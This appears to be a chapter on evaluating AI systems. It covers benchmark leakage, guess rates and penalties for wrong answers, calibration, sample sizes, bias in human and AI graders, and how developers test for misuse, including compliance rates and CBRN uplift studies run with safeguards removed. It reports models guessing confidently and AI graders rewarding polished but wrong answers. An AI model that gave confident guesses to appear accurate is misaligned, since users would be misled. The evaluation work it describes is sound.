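If a team publishes its test questions, they can end up in the training data for later models. A model trained on them may reproduce the answers without being able to answer similar questions, so its score no longer predicts how well it will do in real use. Withholding the reference answers helps, but other people may work them out and post them. Testing another company's model also sends that company the questions, so the contract should specify whether the company may keep them or train on them.

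Comparing scores on public and private questions of the same difficulty can reveal leakage. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models in October 2026. On average, their net scores (explained below) were 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there was no general sign that leakage had raised scores. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, but that alone is weak evidence against leakage, because the correlation would be just as high if leakage had raised every model's public score by 10 points. The small average difference also doesn't rule out that a particular model had learned the public questions.

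Artificial Analysis nevertheless removed public questions from the updated benchmark. It now bases 60% of its overall index on tests with private questions or held-out answers, the first time such tests have made up a majority.

A secret test also becomes less reliable if a team uses it too often. Suppose the team tries 20 versions of its chatbot on the same 500 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. If every version had a true accuracy of 90% and made its errors independently, that version would score about 92.5% by luck. Real versions share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. The team should use one set of questions for everyday work and save another for final decisions.

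Questions also go out of date, or become so easy that nearly every model gets them right. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, deals with ageing and leakage by continuously collecting new problems from coding competitions. But new questions make it harder to compare scores over time. Most models score lower on AA-Omniscience v1.1 than on the first version because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. To keep scores comparable, a team can run the old and new sets on the same version of its system, or replace only a quarter of the questions at a time.

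### Accuracy and guess rate

With C for the number of correct answers, W for wrong answers and A for abstentions, the two basic measures are

accuracy = C / (C + W + A)

guess rate = W / (W + A)

The guess rate is the share of questions a system answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all the questions it did not answer correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 500 |
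| Wrong | 240 | 50 |
| Abstained | 160 | 450 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Guess rate | 60% | 10% |
| Share of given answers that were correct | 71% | 91% |

Model A gives more correct answers, though this may be partly due to guessing. But model B's answers are much more reliable. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would put A first despite its 190 additional errors.

Artificial Analysis publishes both measures for AA-Omniscience, which tests what models can recall. It calls the guess rate the "hallucination rate" and includes partly correct answers in the denominator. In late 2026, the lowest guess rate among leading models was 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium effort, a setting for how much a model reasons) and Gemini 4 Argon. The highest was 59%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55% at the same setting.

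A model with a high guess rate can still give few wrong answers if it answers most questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a *net score* (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Its guess rate is that 12% divided by the 21% of questions it failed to answer correctly, or about 57% (anywhere from 51% to 63%, because the published figures are rounded).

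A low guess rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest guess rate, at 8%. The guess rate is therefore useful only alongside the accuracy or the share of all questions that the system answered wrongly.

A year earlier, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, with guess rates of 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore answered about 39% of all questions wrongly, and GPT-5 about 49%. Fable 5.2's 12% is far lower, even though the newer set no longer includes the easiest questions. Only three leading models in the 2025 results had a net score above zero.

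Jackson and colleagues also suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which knew less but seldom guessed, may work well with search and other tools, because the system can look up an answer when the model declines to give one. A test of recall doesn't measure how well the complete system answers, so the council would still have to test its chatbot with search switched on.

### What a wrong answer should cost

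Accuracy treats a wrong answer and an abstention as equally bad, so a system can only gain by guessing. A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses p points. If a system's chance of being right is c, its expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × p

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means when c / (1 − c) is greater than p. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence t, the tester therefore sets

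p = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of one point, 75% requires three points and 90% requires nine. The table gives the total scores of models A and B under different penalties.

| Confidence needed | Penalty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 600 | 500 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 520 | 483 |
| 50% | 1 | 360 | 450 |
| 75% | 3 | −120 | 350 |
| 90% | 9 | −1,560 | 50 |

Model A scores higher than model B when errors carry no penalty, but lower when each error loses a point. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 0.53 points. A gave 290 more answers than B, and 100 more correct ones, so on balance only 34% of its extra answers were right. They are worth having only if the user would accept an answer with a 34% chance of being correct.

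Real systems involve a similar trade-off. With the consistency check by Kalai and colleagues, described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer correct answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so the check is also worthwhile whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is above 0.53.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the AI is used. If a correct answer from the council's chatbot saves a resident a 10-minute phone call, and a wrong one causes a wasted 90-minute trip, an error wastes nine times as much time as a correct answer saves. The penalty should then be nine points, and the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Errors about housing benefit may harm residents far more than errors about bin collection, in which case the team needs different penalties for the two subjects.

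Artificial Analysis' net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which suits a user who would accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. With a nine-point penalty, Fable 5.2's results would give a score of about −29, which is worse than it would get by abstaining from every question. That score would be unfair if nobody had told the model about the penalty, because it might have abstained more often had it known. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. A tester can then raise the threshold and see whether the model abstains more.

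### Calibration error

The penalty rule works only if a system's confidence matches its results. To measure this, the tester asks for a probability with every answer and groups answers with similar probabilities. For each group, the tester calculates the gap between the average stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct. The *calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

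calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |confidence − share correct|

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 180 | 90% | 5 points |
| 75% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 0 points |

The calibration error here is 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 0, or 8 points. Overconfidence in the middle group would lower the system's score if each correct answer gained one point and each wrong answer lost two. Under that rule, the system should answer only when it is at least 67% confident. It would give the 200 answers in the middle group because it rates them at 75%. It would gain 120 points for the correct ones and lose 160 for the wrong ones, a net loss of 40 points that it could have avoided by abstaining.

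A system can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence isn't useful. For example, a system that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero, but users can't tell which answers to check. Among equally well-calibrated systems, the *Brier score* is better for those whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The system in the example would score 0.16, while one that stated 100% confidence in every correct answer and 0% in every wrong one would score 0, the best possible score.

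Small groups also make calibration look worse than it is. If each group has only 20 answers and a true accuracy of 80%, even a perfectly calibrated system will show an average gap of about 7 points between its confidence and its measured accuracy by chance.

### How many questions a test needs

Any test covers only a sample of the questions that people might ask, so its result will differ somewhat from the system's true accuracy. For n questions and an accuracy of a, the usual 95% margin of error is

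1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

With 500 questions and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 2.6 points. If the team drew many such samples, about 95% of them would give a result within 2.6 points of the true figure. The team would need four times as many questions to halve the margin.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies such statistics to the testing of language models. Some leaderboards now publish margins of error. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which test AI agents on professional tasks such as legal and banking work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points. Claude Opus 5.5 is second with 73.5%, plus or minus 4.9. If the two results came from separate samples, the margin of error for their difference would be √(4.7² + 4.9²), or about 6.8 points. The 2-point lead is well within that margin, so these figures don't show which model is better.

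Detecting a small decline takes many more questions than most teams expect. Suppose an update lowers the chatbot's accuracy from 90% to 88%, and the team tests each version on a separate random sample. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the decline (80% *power*) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of questions it needs for each version is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02²

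or about 3,800. The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the desired power.

The team needs far fewer questions if it gives both versions the same ones. Separate samples differ by luck, because one may contain more hard questions than the other. When both versions answer the same questions, this source of error disappears, and only the questions on which their results differ matter. Suppose the update makes 4% of answers newly wrong and 2% newly right. The calculation becomes

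(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 − 0.02²) / 0.02²

or about 1,200 questions. If the two versions made their errors independently, their results would differ on about 20% of the questions and the advantage would vanish. Versions of the same system usually share most of their errors.

Even with shared questions, 500 may be too few. In the same example, the team would find about 20 newly wrong answers and 10 newly right ones. If the update had made no difference overall, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 10% of the time, as often as 30 coin tosses give at least 20 heads or at least 20 tails. The team can also read the 20 newly wrong answers. If 15 of them concern parking permits, it has a good idea where to look for a problem.

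A system may answer the same question differently each time, so it makes sense to ask each question more than once. But repeating a question reduces the margin of error less than adding a new one. If a chatbot answers 500 questions four times each instead of once, and its attempts at the same question have a correlation of 0.8, the margin of error falls only from 2.6 to 2.4 points. With 2,000 different questions asked once each, it would be 1.3 points.

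Rare errors need a separate calculation. If a team sees no dangerous answers in n questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For example, a model that gives no dangerous answers to 300 test questions could still give about one in every hundred answers.

### Results by language, subject and length

An overall accuracy score can change even when the system doesn't, because people start asking different questions. If the council samples 1,000 new questions from its logs in January and again in June, the June score could be higher only because the questions were easier.

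| | English questions | Accuracy | Polish questions | Accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 900 | 92% | 100 | 70% | 89.8% |
| June | 600 | 93% | 400 | 73% | 85.0% |

The chatbot improved in both languages, but its overall accuracy fell by almost 5 points because more people asked in Polish, the language it handles worse. A manager who saw only the last column might cancel a useful update. Looking only at English would be just as misleading, because it would hide the poor service Polish speakers receive.

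The team needs a sample of Polish-speaking residents' own questions, because they may ask about things a translated English test would miss, such as how to prove an address with foreign documents. It also needs native Polish speakers to grade the answers. In the news audit, broadcasters similarly tested the assistants in their own languages.

But even a large test can have few answers in each subgroup. The audit's 3,000 answers average about 54 for each assistant in each language. With a fault rate of 45%, the margin of error for a group that size is about 13 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for the whole audit. The real margins are probably wider, because answers to the same question are related and journalists in different countries may grade differently. The audit therefore supports a general statement about AI assistants much better than a ranking of four products in a single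 language.

Accuracy should also be reported separately for each subject, because a model that does well on one may do poorly on another. Artificial Analysis publishes separate net scores for each field in AA-Omniscience, and for each programming language within software engineering. A law firm choosing a model should give the legal score more weight than the average, and then test the model on the firm's own questions.

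A team should decide which groups of questions to compare before seeing the results. If it compares two versions in 20 independent groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. An unexpected decline in one small group is therefore weak evidence on its own, but a good reason to collect more questions of that kind.

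A long answer has more chances to contain an error. If each claim has a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has a 90% chance of being completely correct, but an answer with 50 claims has only a 36% chance. If a system starts writing longer answers, it can therefore give more people at least one false statement even if the share of correct claims stays the same. The team should report results separately for short, medium and long answers.

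The same arithmetic helps explain some very low scores. GDP.pdf, a benchmark by the company Surge AI, tests whether models can combine information from professional documents, including tables, charts and footnotes. It uses 100 documents totaling 4,592 pages, and experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion. In September 2026, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of the tasks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Far fewer than two thirds of its statements may have been wrong, because a model that met each of 12 independent criteria 90% of the time would pass only 28% of such tasks.

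### Grading whole pieces of work

When people ask AI for a finished report or chart, counting correct claims measures only part of what they need. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on this kind of work, using 11 tasks of its own in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help.

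Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria. As Hong and colleagues explain, this doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job. The criteria they met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it. In one design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too crowded to communicate its point.

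A draft with a partial score may still save time if someone can find and fix its faults quickly. To find out, a tester would have to time the repairs, because two drafts that both meet 65% of the criteria may need very different amounts of work.

The choice of tasks also affected the average. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has since partly automated that step. The 65% therefore applies to work that is still difficult for models, not to everything Epoch's staff do.

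In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees, even though those two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This is good evidence that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee acceptable work, but the tasks are few and come from a single research organisation. If a model's scores on 11 tasks had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for its average would be about 13 points, so a test of this size can reveal large shortcomings but can't reliably rank models with similar scores.

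## How good writing misleads the people and models that grade answers

An accuracy score is only as reliable as the grader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is easy when the grader can check against a reference answer, such as the price of a parking permit. But long answers often contain claims that no reference answer covers, and some public leaderboards use no reference answers at all. Graders then have to judge for themselves, and the cues that influence ordinary readers can influence them too.

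### Human graders

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), using online crowd workers and models that are now long out of date. One group of workers marked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and refusals. Another group rated the overall quality of the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less, so a tester who collected only overall ratings could easily have missed a decline in accuracy.

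The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models answer in an authoritative or a cautious tone, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowd workers overlooked factual errors in general, but overlooked more of them in the assertive answers. They also found more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. (The researchers acknowledge that their own marks may not be unbiased.)

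Carelessness doesn't explain these results. Some pairs included an answer to a different question as an attention check, and workers rated it lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these answers as less factual, even though an answer to the wrong question can be true. Their bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts. Inattention can still be a problem with long texts. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that only 24% of crowd workers passed a check designed to be easy.

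Academics also rely on surface cues. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three researchers in communication technology evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote which answer. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on features such as an answer's length and number of references, and sometimes gave good marks to answers with poor sources. They also confused the criteria, for example by treating correctness as depth. When a chatbot planned a train journey without giving a timetable, one evaluator gave the plan the lowest score for relevance, another the middle score and the third the highest.

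The study can't show that denser tasks caused the change, because the questions and scoring forms also changed between rounds. It had three evaluators and 23 questions, so it describes how grading can go wrong but not how often.

### Leaderboards based on votes

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then gives each AI model the rating that best fits its wins and losses. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called *style control*, which adds differences in style to the same calculation:

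chance that A wins = σ(rating of A − rating of B + Σ γ × style difference)

The function σ converts the total into a probability, and each γ is the estimated influence of one feature. The ratings then reflect how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and the same number of headings, bold phrases and lists. The researchers measure length differences relative to the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

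Style control moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. Length was by far the most influential style factor. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a similar leaderboard run by the French government. They measured only the text users could see when they voted, and controlled for which model wrote each answer. The table shows how much a typical difference in each feature (one standard deviation) changed an answer's odds of winning.

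| Feature | Adjusted for other formatting | Adjusted for all measured features |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (could be chance) |
| Emojis | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% (could be chance) | +2.4% |
| Length | not included | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | not included | +16.8% |

Varied vocabulary here means a high share of different words in each stretch of 50 words. Technical terms may account for some of this variety, so it isn't necessarily a matter of style. Readability made little difference.

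If two models are equally matched, an 11% rise in the odds increases the chance of winning only from 50% to 52.6%. But a model that uses a lot of bold text has this advantage in nearly every vote, which can change its rank considerably. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

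This doesn't prove that the adjusted ranking is better, because a longer answer may win by being more complete. A typical difference in length raised the longer answer's odds of winning by 44.6% among short answers, but by only 6.3% among long ones. We would expect this if short answers often leave out something useful, but also if graders simply like length and care less about it as answers get longer.

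Removing the influence of style didn't bring the ranking closer to tests of ability, as it should have if style only distorted the votes. For 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. This fell to 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and 0.64 after adjustment for all features. Both declines could be due to chance, so they don't show that the raw ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and running experiments that vary only the formatting of answers.

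### AI graders

Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers often use language models as graders. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five AI graders for bias toward formatting and length. In the formatting test, each pair of answers had the same content, once in plain prose and once with headings, bold text or lists, so an unbiased grader should have declared a tie. The length test paired an answer with a version about 2.8 times as long. The table shows how often each grader preferred the formatted or longer version minus how often it preferred the other. A grader that always chose the formatted or longer version would score 1.

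| AI grader | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to represent human taste, but the gap is large. All five graders usually preferred a complete answer to one cut off partway, so they did not favour length blindly. Newer models may behave differently.

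Soumik also tried better instructions, asking Claude to reason step by step, score five criteria and judge each pair in both orders. This raised Claude's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points on one benchmark. The gain is useful for predicting what people like, but style biases human preferences too, so closer agreement with them doesn't show that a grader has become better at spotting errors.

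An AI grader can also score well on a benchmark by relying on how answers look. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that grade answers about images. The models were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative-looking answer was wrong in 32% of cases, but only slightly more often than guessing when it was wrong in half of them. A team should therefore test its grader on a set in which the more informative-looking answer is wrong half the time.

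It is less clear whether AI graders favour their own writing. A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for not separating bias from quality. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same product, research paper or film. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. But models chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than its general appeal would predict, a difference that could be due to chance.

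The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and other research has had mixed results. Żatuchin cites a study of 20 AI graders in which eight favoured their own answers over equally good ones and nine did the opposite. Several other studies found that graders favoured models from their own family by 3 to 12 points. Using a grader from a different company is therefore a sensible precaution, but it won't remove preferences that models from different companies share.

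### Grading claims before prose

One remedy is to check an answer's facts before its style can influence the grader. One person or model extracts the claims and removes any persuasive tone. For example, "You'll be pleased to hear that your permit is definitely valid city-wide!" becomes "A resident's permit is valid on every street in the city." A grader who hasn't seen the answer checks each claim against sources. Someone then reads the whole answer to look for omissions or misleading emphasis. The team should also compare some of the extracted claims with the original answer, because dropping a word such as "usually" can turn a true claim into a false one.

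Graders need facts as well as reference answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that, in one set of 624 answers, AI graders with only reference answers passed 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. Graders that also received retrieved facts gave much higher scores to right answers missing from the references.

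Accuracy and fluency should have separate scores, preferably from different graders. Asking one grader for both scores may not be enough, since crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study let their general impression of an answer affect their marks for factual errors. The team also shouldn't average the two scores, because a beautifully written false answer would then get a middling score.

### Comparing matched rewrites

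To find out how much style affects its own grader, a team can rewrite answers without changing their claims. It might take 200 right answers and 200 wrong ones and produce a plain and a polished version of each. A second person confirms that both versions make the same claims with the same degree of certainty. The grader then sees one version of each answer, chosen at random. The results might look like this:

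| | Plain versions passed | Polished versions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 93% | 95% |
| Wrong answers | 45% | 60% |

Polish hardly changes how often the grader passes right answers here, but it makes the grader pass many more wrong ones. For a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, better prose alone would raise the reported pass rate from 83.4% to 88%. A team that saw only those two figures would probably conclude that the chatbot had become more accurate.

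If the effect is large, the team can rewrite all answers in the same plain style before grading them. In one study that Żatuchin cites, rewriting both answers in a single style reduced graders' preference for their own text by a third to a half.

### Planting known errors

A team can measure how many errors a grader misses by planting errors in the work being graded. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) tested seven AI graders, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on a data science project. The researchers made seven copies of the project and planted a different error in each. One copy had a headline finding that contradicted the actual result, and another described an association as a causal effect. The graders gave the original project an average of 95%. The only error that lowered the mark substantially was a script that generated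 random numbers and presented them as earthquake data from the US Geological Survey.

Some of the other errors, such as a reference to a table that didn't exist, deserved only a small deduction, but a wrong main conclusion is much more serious. Although the test used a single project, it shows that even recent models can give high marks to work with this flaw.

Conceptual errors seem particularly hard for AI graders to catch. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 wrong digits and 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated rule, in correct solutions to engineering problems. Four AI graders saw each altered step and, separately, the original. An error counted as caught only if the grader flagged the altered step and not the original, so a grader couldn't score well by flagging everything. The graders flagged at most about a third of the conceptual errors.

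The grader should also have to say what is wrong. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), an AI grader gets credit for its explanation only if it names the planted error, so saying that the other answer is "more accurate" gets no credit. A person should review some of the results, because an answer may contain a real error that nobody planted. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) has a separate category for cases where the grader reports such an error, which would otherwise count as false alarms.

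Planted errors should resemble the ones the system makes, and writing them often takes a subject expert. The ten experts who evaluated answers about research papers for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) all found incorrect answers. Some answers had the right general concept but a wrong value or term, while others were based on a misreading of a figure or equation. Crowd workers are unlikely to notice such errors, however carefully they read.

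Experts need testing too. *DeepFact* (2026) measured the reliability of PhD-level specialists by hiding claims with known answers among those each specialist was checking. The same method works for any human grader, as long as the planted claims don't stand out.

Adding AI graders helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *HALLMARK* (2026), three models from different companies judged whether citations were real. Their majority verdict was right for 97.5% of 80 invented citations but only 32.7% of 52 real papers. A test of only invented citations would have missed the panel's high error rate on real papers.

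### Correcting the score

Once a team knows how often its grader makes mistakes, it can correct the reported score. Suppose an AI grader passes 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and the council's chatbot is right 80% of the time. The grader will then pass

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88

or 88% of the answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse this calculation with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If p is the reported pass rate, s the share of right answers that the grader passes and f the share of wrong answers that it passes, then

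true accuracy = (p − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.88 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or 80%. To estimate s and f, the team has people grade a sample of the answers and compares their marks with the AI grader's.

The uncorrected score also understates progress. If the chatbot's accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, the reported pass rate would rise only from 88% to 91.5%, because the grader's errors shrink any change in accuracy to 35% of its size (s − f).

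The formula fails if the grader passes right and wrong answers equally often, because s − f is then zero and the pass rate contains no information about accuracy. When s − f is small, the correction magnifies chance errors. If people grade 200 random answers to estimate s and f, and the AI grader marks another 500, the corrected accuracy has a margin of error of about 14 points by Lee and colleagues' formula. Even with unlimited AI grading, the margin would be about 12 points. The 200 human grades alone would give an estimate of the chatbot's accuracy with a margin of 5.5 points, so the team would do better to ignore this AI grader.

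A more reliable grader can make AI grading worthwhile. If a chatbot is 80% accurate and the grader is equally good at judging right and wrong answers, the grader would have to judge about 89% of each correctly before unlimited AI grading could beat the human sample alone. None of the seven AI graders that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the equivalent standard, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

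Planted errors can also make the correction inaccurate. If they are easier to notice than the chatbot's own errors, the estimate of f will be too low. For example, if the grader passes only 40% of the planted errors but 60% of the real ones, the formula would give an accuracy of 87% instead of 80%. Planted errors are useful for finding a grader's weaknesses, but s and f should come from real answers.

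A change in style can cause the same problem. Suppose an update leaves the chatbot's accuracy at 80% but makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that the grader passes 70% of them instead of 60%. The reported pass rate rises to 90%. If the team corrects this rate using the old values of s and f, it will estimate accuracy at 85.7%, an apparent gain of almost 6 points when accuracy has not changed.

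*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example with two small models and a set of biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw grades from Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same s and f widened that gap to 33 points, with a margin of error that ruled out a tie. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with an s − f of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

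Estimating s and f separately for each model removed the false certainty but left a margin of error too wide to be useful. Another method starts with human grades for each model's answers and uses the AI grades only to refine the result. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, about 15 points, was too high. Fiedler recommends reporting s and f for each model, with margins of error, and making weaker claims when the grader is poor or its error rates differ between models. A team that updates its chatbot would therefore need people to grade a new sample of answers whenever the style changes.

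## How to test whether a system can be misused

A team that tests for misuse should first list the harms it is worried about, who might attempt them and what it could safely measure. The council's chatbot needs only a short list, mostly about fraud. A company that develops a general-purpose model needs a longer one, such as this:

| Harm | Who might attempt it | What testers could measure |
|---|---|---|
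| Fraud | A scammer without technical skills | How many consenting volunteers fall for a mock scam |
| Disinformation | A political campaign, a government or the chatbot's own provider | How far opinions shift, and how many people the message reaches |
| Cyberattack | A beginner, or a skilled hacker who wants to work faster | How far people get into a practice network |
| Biological or chemical harm | A novice, or a trained scientist | Progress in a safe laboratory task, or experts' grades for a written plan |
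| Abuse of individuals | A stalker or a former partner | How much private information people find about a volunteer who has agreed to it |

In a misuse test, who is using the system matters as much as the harm they could cause. Basic advice that greatly improves a beginner's chances may be of no use to an expert who already knows it. But an expert may be able to fix a flawed plan that a beginner could not use.

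The team tests four things for each harm and actor. Testers check whether the model has the necessary knowledge by asking it hard questions from the field, with safeguards switched off so that they don't mistake a refusal for ignorance. They check whether it will comply by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it answers. *BioTIER* (2026) is a benchmark of this kind for biology. They check whether the model's help improves a person's results by running an *uplift study*, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the AI system. Finally, specialists check whether the safeguards hold by trying to get harmful help from the finished product, with its filters and account checks in place.

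A worrying answer to one question doesn't settle the others. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That showed that o3 had the knowledge, but not whether it would help a malicious user or whether a beginner could use its help.

### Why a count of harmful answers can mislead

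Suppose testers send a model 200 harmful requests and it answers 60 of them, a compliance rate of 30%. An expert finds that 15 of the answers are accurate and complete enough to be useful, but that 10 of those contain only information a web search would have found. The model gave useful new information for 5 of the 200 requests, or 2.5%.

The next version answers 40 requests, and 30 of its answers are usable. Its compliance rate has fallen to 20%, but the number of usable answers has doubled. A developer that tracked only compliance would report the new version as an improvement.

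Wrong instructions can be as fluent, detailed and well organised as right ones, so a grader without the relevant expertise will tend to count both as dangerous. A large study at Amazon found that even experts' ratings of instructions can be a poor guide to what people achieve with them.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a model before its release. They recruited 527 people with little training in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) fields and had them write plans for a fictional attack. Some used only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

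The researchers counted the model's help as *material uplift* only if the improvement was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. The experts rated the model's instructions as equal to those of an experienced teacher with a PhD, or better, in 69% of chemical cases, 68% of radiological, 26% of nuclear and 19% of biological. All four figures were above the researchers' 10% threshold for concern, but the model gave material uplift only in the radiological domain.

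The rule is strict, so the model may still have helped some people in the other three domains, where it did not meet the rule. In at least one domain, the results for new plans and revised plans pointed in opposite directions, and testing only one type would not have shown this difference. The experts had to estimate whether each plan would work because carrying one out would have been unethical. After Amazon added safeguards to the model, Gupta and colleagues repeated the test, and the results no longer exceeded the thresholds.

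Laboratory instructions can also fail because of a single error. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark for planning common genetic laboratory work, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable protocol in 27% of attempts. Most failures were near misses rather than gaps in basic knowledge, with errors that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely check for. With ten attempts per task, the model solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once. That would greatly help an expert who could pick out the correct protocol, but a novice might be unable to tell which of ten convincing protocols to use.

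### A randomised trial in a real laboratory

The research organisation Active Site tested what novices can do with such advice in a laboratory. Its study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no scientific instruction. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

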